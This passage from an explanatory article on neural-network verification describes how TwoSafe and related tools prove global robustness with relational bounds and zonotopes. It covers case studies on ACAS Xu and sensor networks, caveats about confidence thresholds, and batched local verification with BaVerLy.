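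The guarantee has to cover images of static as well as handwritten digits, so the 61% threshold seems far stricter than digits alone would need. A rotation of 1° hardly changes a digit, but it can change many pixels a lot in an image where neighbouring pixels alternate between black and white. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen looked for label changes using 70,000 pictures from the dataset, the highest lead at which they found one was only 10%. Excluding static from the proof would require a formal definition of a realistic picture.

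### Tracking the difference between two runs

TwoSafe, a tool Athavale and colleagues built in 2026, uses bound propagation instead of an exact encoding. It computes bounds for each of the two runs and for the difference between the runs.

The two-input network from the first section shows why this helps. Its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which lies between 0 and 2 on the unit square. Suppose the inputs to the two runs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Subtracting the bounds for the separate runs gives a difference of up to 2, even though the bounds are exact, because it ignores how close the inputs are.

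We can also track the difference between the two runs directly. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between their inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The value going into the first neuron differs by d₁ + d₂ and the value going into the second by d₁ − d₂, so neither differs by more than 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4, which is twice the true maximum of 0.2.

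*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) closes gaps like this by splitting on whether a neuron's value rises or falls between the runs. If d₁ − d₂ is positive, the second neuron adds at most d₁ − d₂, so the total is at most 2d₁, or 0.2. If it is negative, the second neuron adds nothing, so the total is at most d₁ + d₂, again 0.2. One split gives the exact answer here. The method isn't complete, because it doesn't determine how much of a difference each ReLU passes on. It proves the version of global robustness that limits the outputs, and on 817 problems it outperformed splitting on whether individual neurons are on or off.

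### How TwoSafe represents pairs of inputs

TwoSafe stores its bounds as zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a linear formula in a shared list of variables that each run from −1 to 1. Because two values can depend on the same variable, the zonotope records how they are related. Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable for the error of its straight-line approximation.

The first step is to describe all pairs of inputs within ε of each other. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

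x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

The shared variable a moves both inputs across the domain together, while b and c move them separately by up to 0.05 each. Each input can reach any value from 0 to 1, but the two never differ by more than 0.1. Simpler formulas fail because separate variables for x and y could let the inputs differ by as much as 1, and adding a term of ±0.1 to y alone could take it outside the domain.

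TwoSafe splits one of the variables a, b and c, because cutting the domain at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Cutting a at zero gives one piece in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another in which they lie between 0.45 and 1. The overlap ensures that no pair is lost.

At the output, TwoSafe uses linear programs to check whether one run could confidently choose one class while the other run chose a different one. If this is impossible for every pair of classes, TwoSafe has proved robustness for that piece. Otherwise it looks for a real counterexample or splits the piece again. A higher confidence threshold τ makes the proof easier because switching between two confident predictions then requires a larger change in one class's lead over the other. At τ = 99%, the lead must fall from at least 4.6 to −4.6 or below, a drop of at least 9.2. At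 60%, a drop of 0.8 is enough.

Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the formulas describe exactly the allowed pairs and that splitting loses none of them. They proved on paper that the whole algorithm is sound. These proofs are about the algorithm, so they don't rule out bugs in the code or rounding errors in Gurobi, which solves the linear programs.

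### Four case studies

The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours. TwoSafe tested thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, but only 60% on the law school network and only 60%, 70% and 99% on ACAS Xu.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (will a student pass the bar exam?) | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60%, 1.5 s | 60%, 2 s |
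| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90%, 0.7 s | 80%, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70%, 1.9 hours | 60%, 1.9 hours |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60%, 1.4 s | 60%, 11 s |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99%, 2.5 s | 90%, 11 s |

The 2024 solver handled only the law school network. It reported false counterexamples or timed out on the particle classifier, and it ran out of memory on the activity network.

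TwoSafe proved properties of the activity network without splitting, even though this network has by far the most inputs. The network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make networks easier to verify. For ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, TwoSafe needed up to 168,798 splits. When one pass wasn't enough for the activity network, at ε = 0.01 and lower thresholds, TwoSafe usually timed out or ran out of memory, though at a threshold of 60% it found a counterexample to the symmetric property.

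The sensor inputs run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is only 1/200 of their range, but the proof covers changes of this size everywhere in a 561-dimensional box. The ACAS Xu result is much less global because its input limits, which match those of property 1 in the Reluplex experiments, cover a tiny part of the full operating range.

### Which inputs get the guarantee

If no input reaches the confidence threshold, the property holds trivially. TwoSafe therefore checks the network's confidence at the centre of each of its pieces. It found an input that reaches the threshold for every network except the ACAS Xu networks. Those were trained to reproduce scores from a lookup table, not probabilities, so their softmax confidence may never reach 60% in this region.

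Finding one confident input is a weak test. Athavale and colleagues don't report what share of real sensor readings or particle collisions exceeds the confidence threshold. The input they found also doesn't show that the network is ever confident about a second class, and if it isn't, there is no other class to confuse with the first.

The threshold means little on its own, because confidence depends on the scale of the scores. With two classes, a lead of 4 means a confidence of 98%. Dividing all scores by 10 leaves every label unchanged but lowers the confidence to 60%. A developer could make almost any network pass at a 90% threshold by shrinking its scores until no prediction is that confident. Rescaling doesn't change VHAGaR's percentages, since they compare each lead with the largest possible one.

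Sometimes a property holds only at an extremely high confidence threshold. The 2024 solver also checked fairness, which requires that changing an attribute such as a person's ethnicity does not change a confident prediction. For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the solver found counterexamples at 99% confidence but proved the property at 99.9%, after almost three hours.

None of these properties depends on the correct label. A network that labels every picture a cat with 99% confidence is perfectly robust, and so is one that confidently swaps cats and dogs, provided its confidence is low for inputs between the two classes. Developers therefore still have to measure accuracy on labelled data. The most useful figure would be the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly with confidence above the threshold for which robustness was proved.

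Once someone has proved a threshold, using it takes almost no computation. The system runs the network on a new input and checks whether the confidence is high enough, without running a verifier again, even if the input is unlike any in the test set. Lipschitz-bounded networks also allow a quick check, but developers have to build them for it, whereas VHAGaR and TwoSafe work on ordinary ReLU networks if they are small enough.

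### Verifying many balls together

For larger networks, developers usually verify only local robustness around each image in a test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) speeds this up by verifying the ε-balls around several images at once.

Their tool, BaVerLy, groups images that turn similar sets of neurons on and off. It analyses each ball separately up to a middle layer and merges the balls there, where images of the same class have become more alike. Merging them at the input would add too many other images, because even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy separately checks the ball that may contain a counterexample and continues with the others.

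On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the balls one by one, and in the best case it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. It is sound and complete for the balls it is given, but a new image still needs a separate proof.
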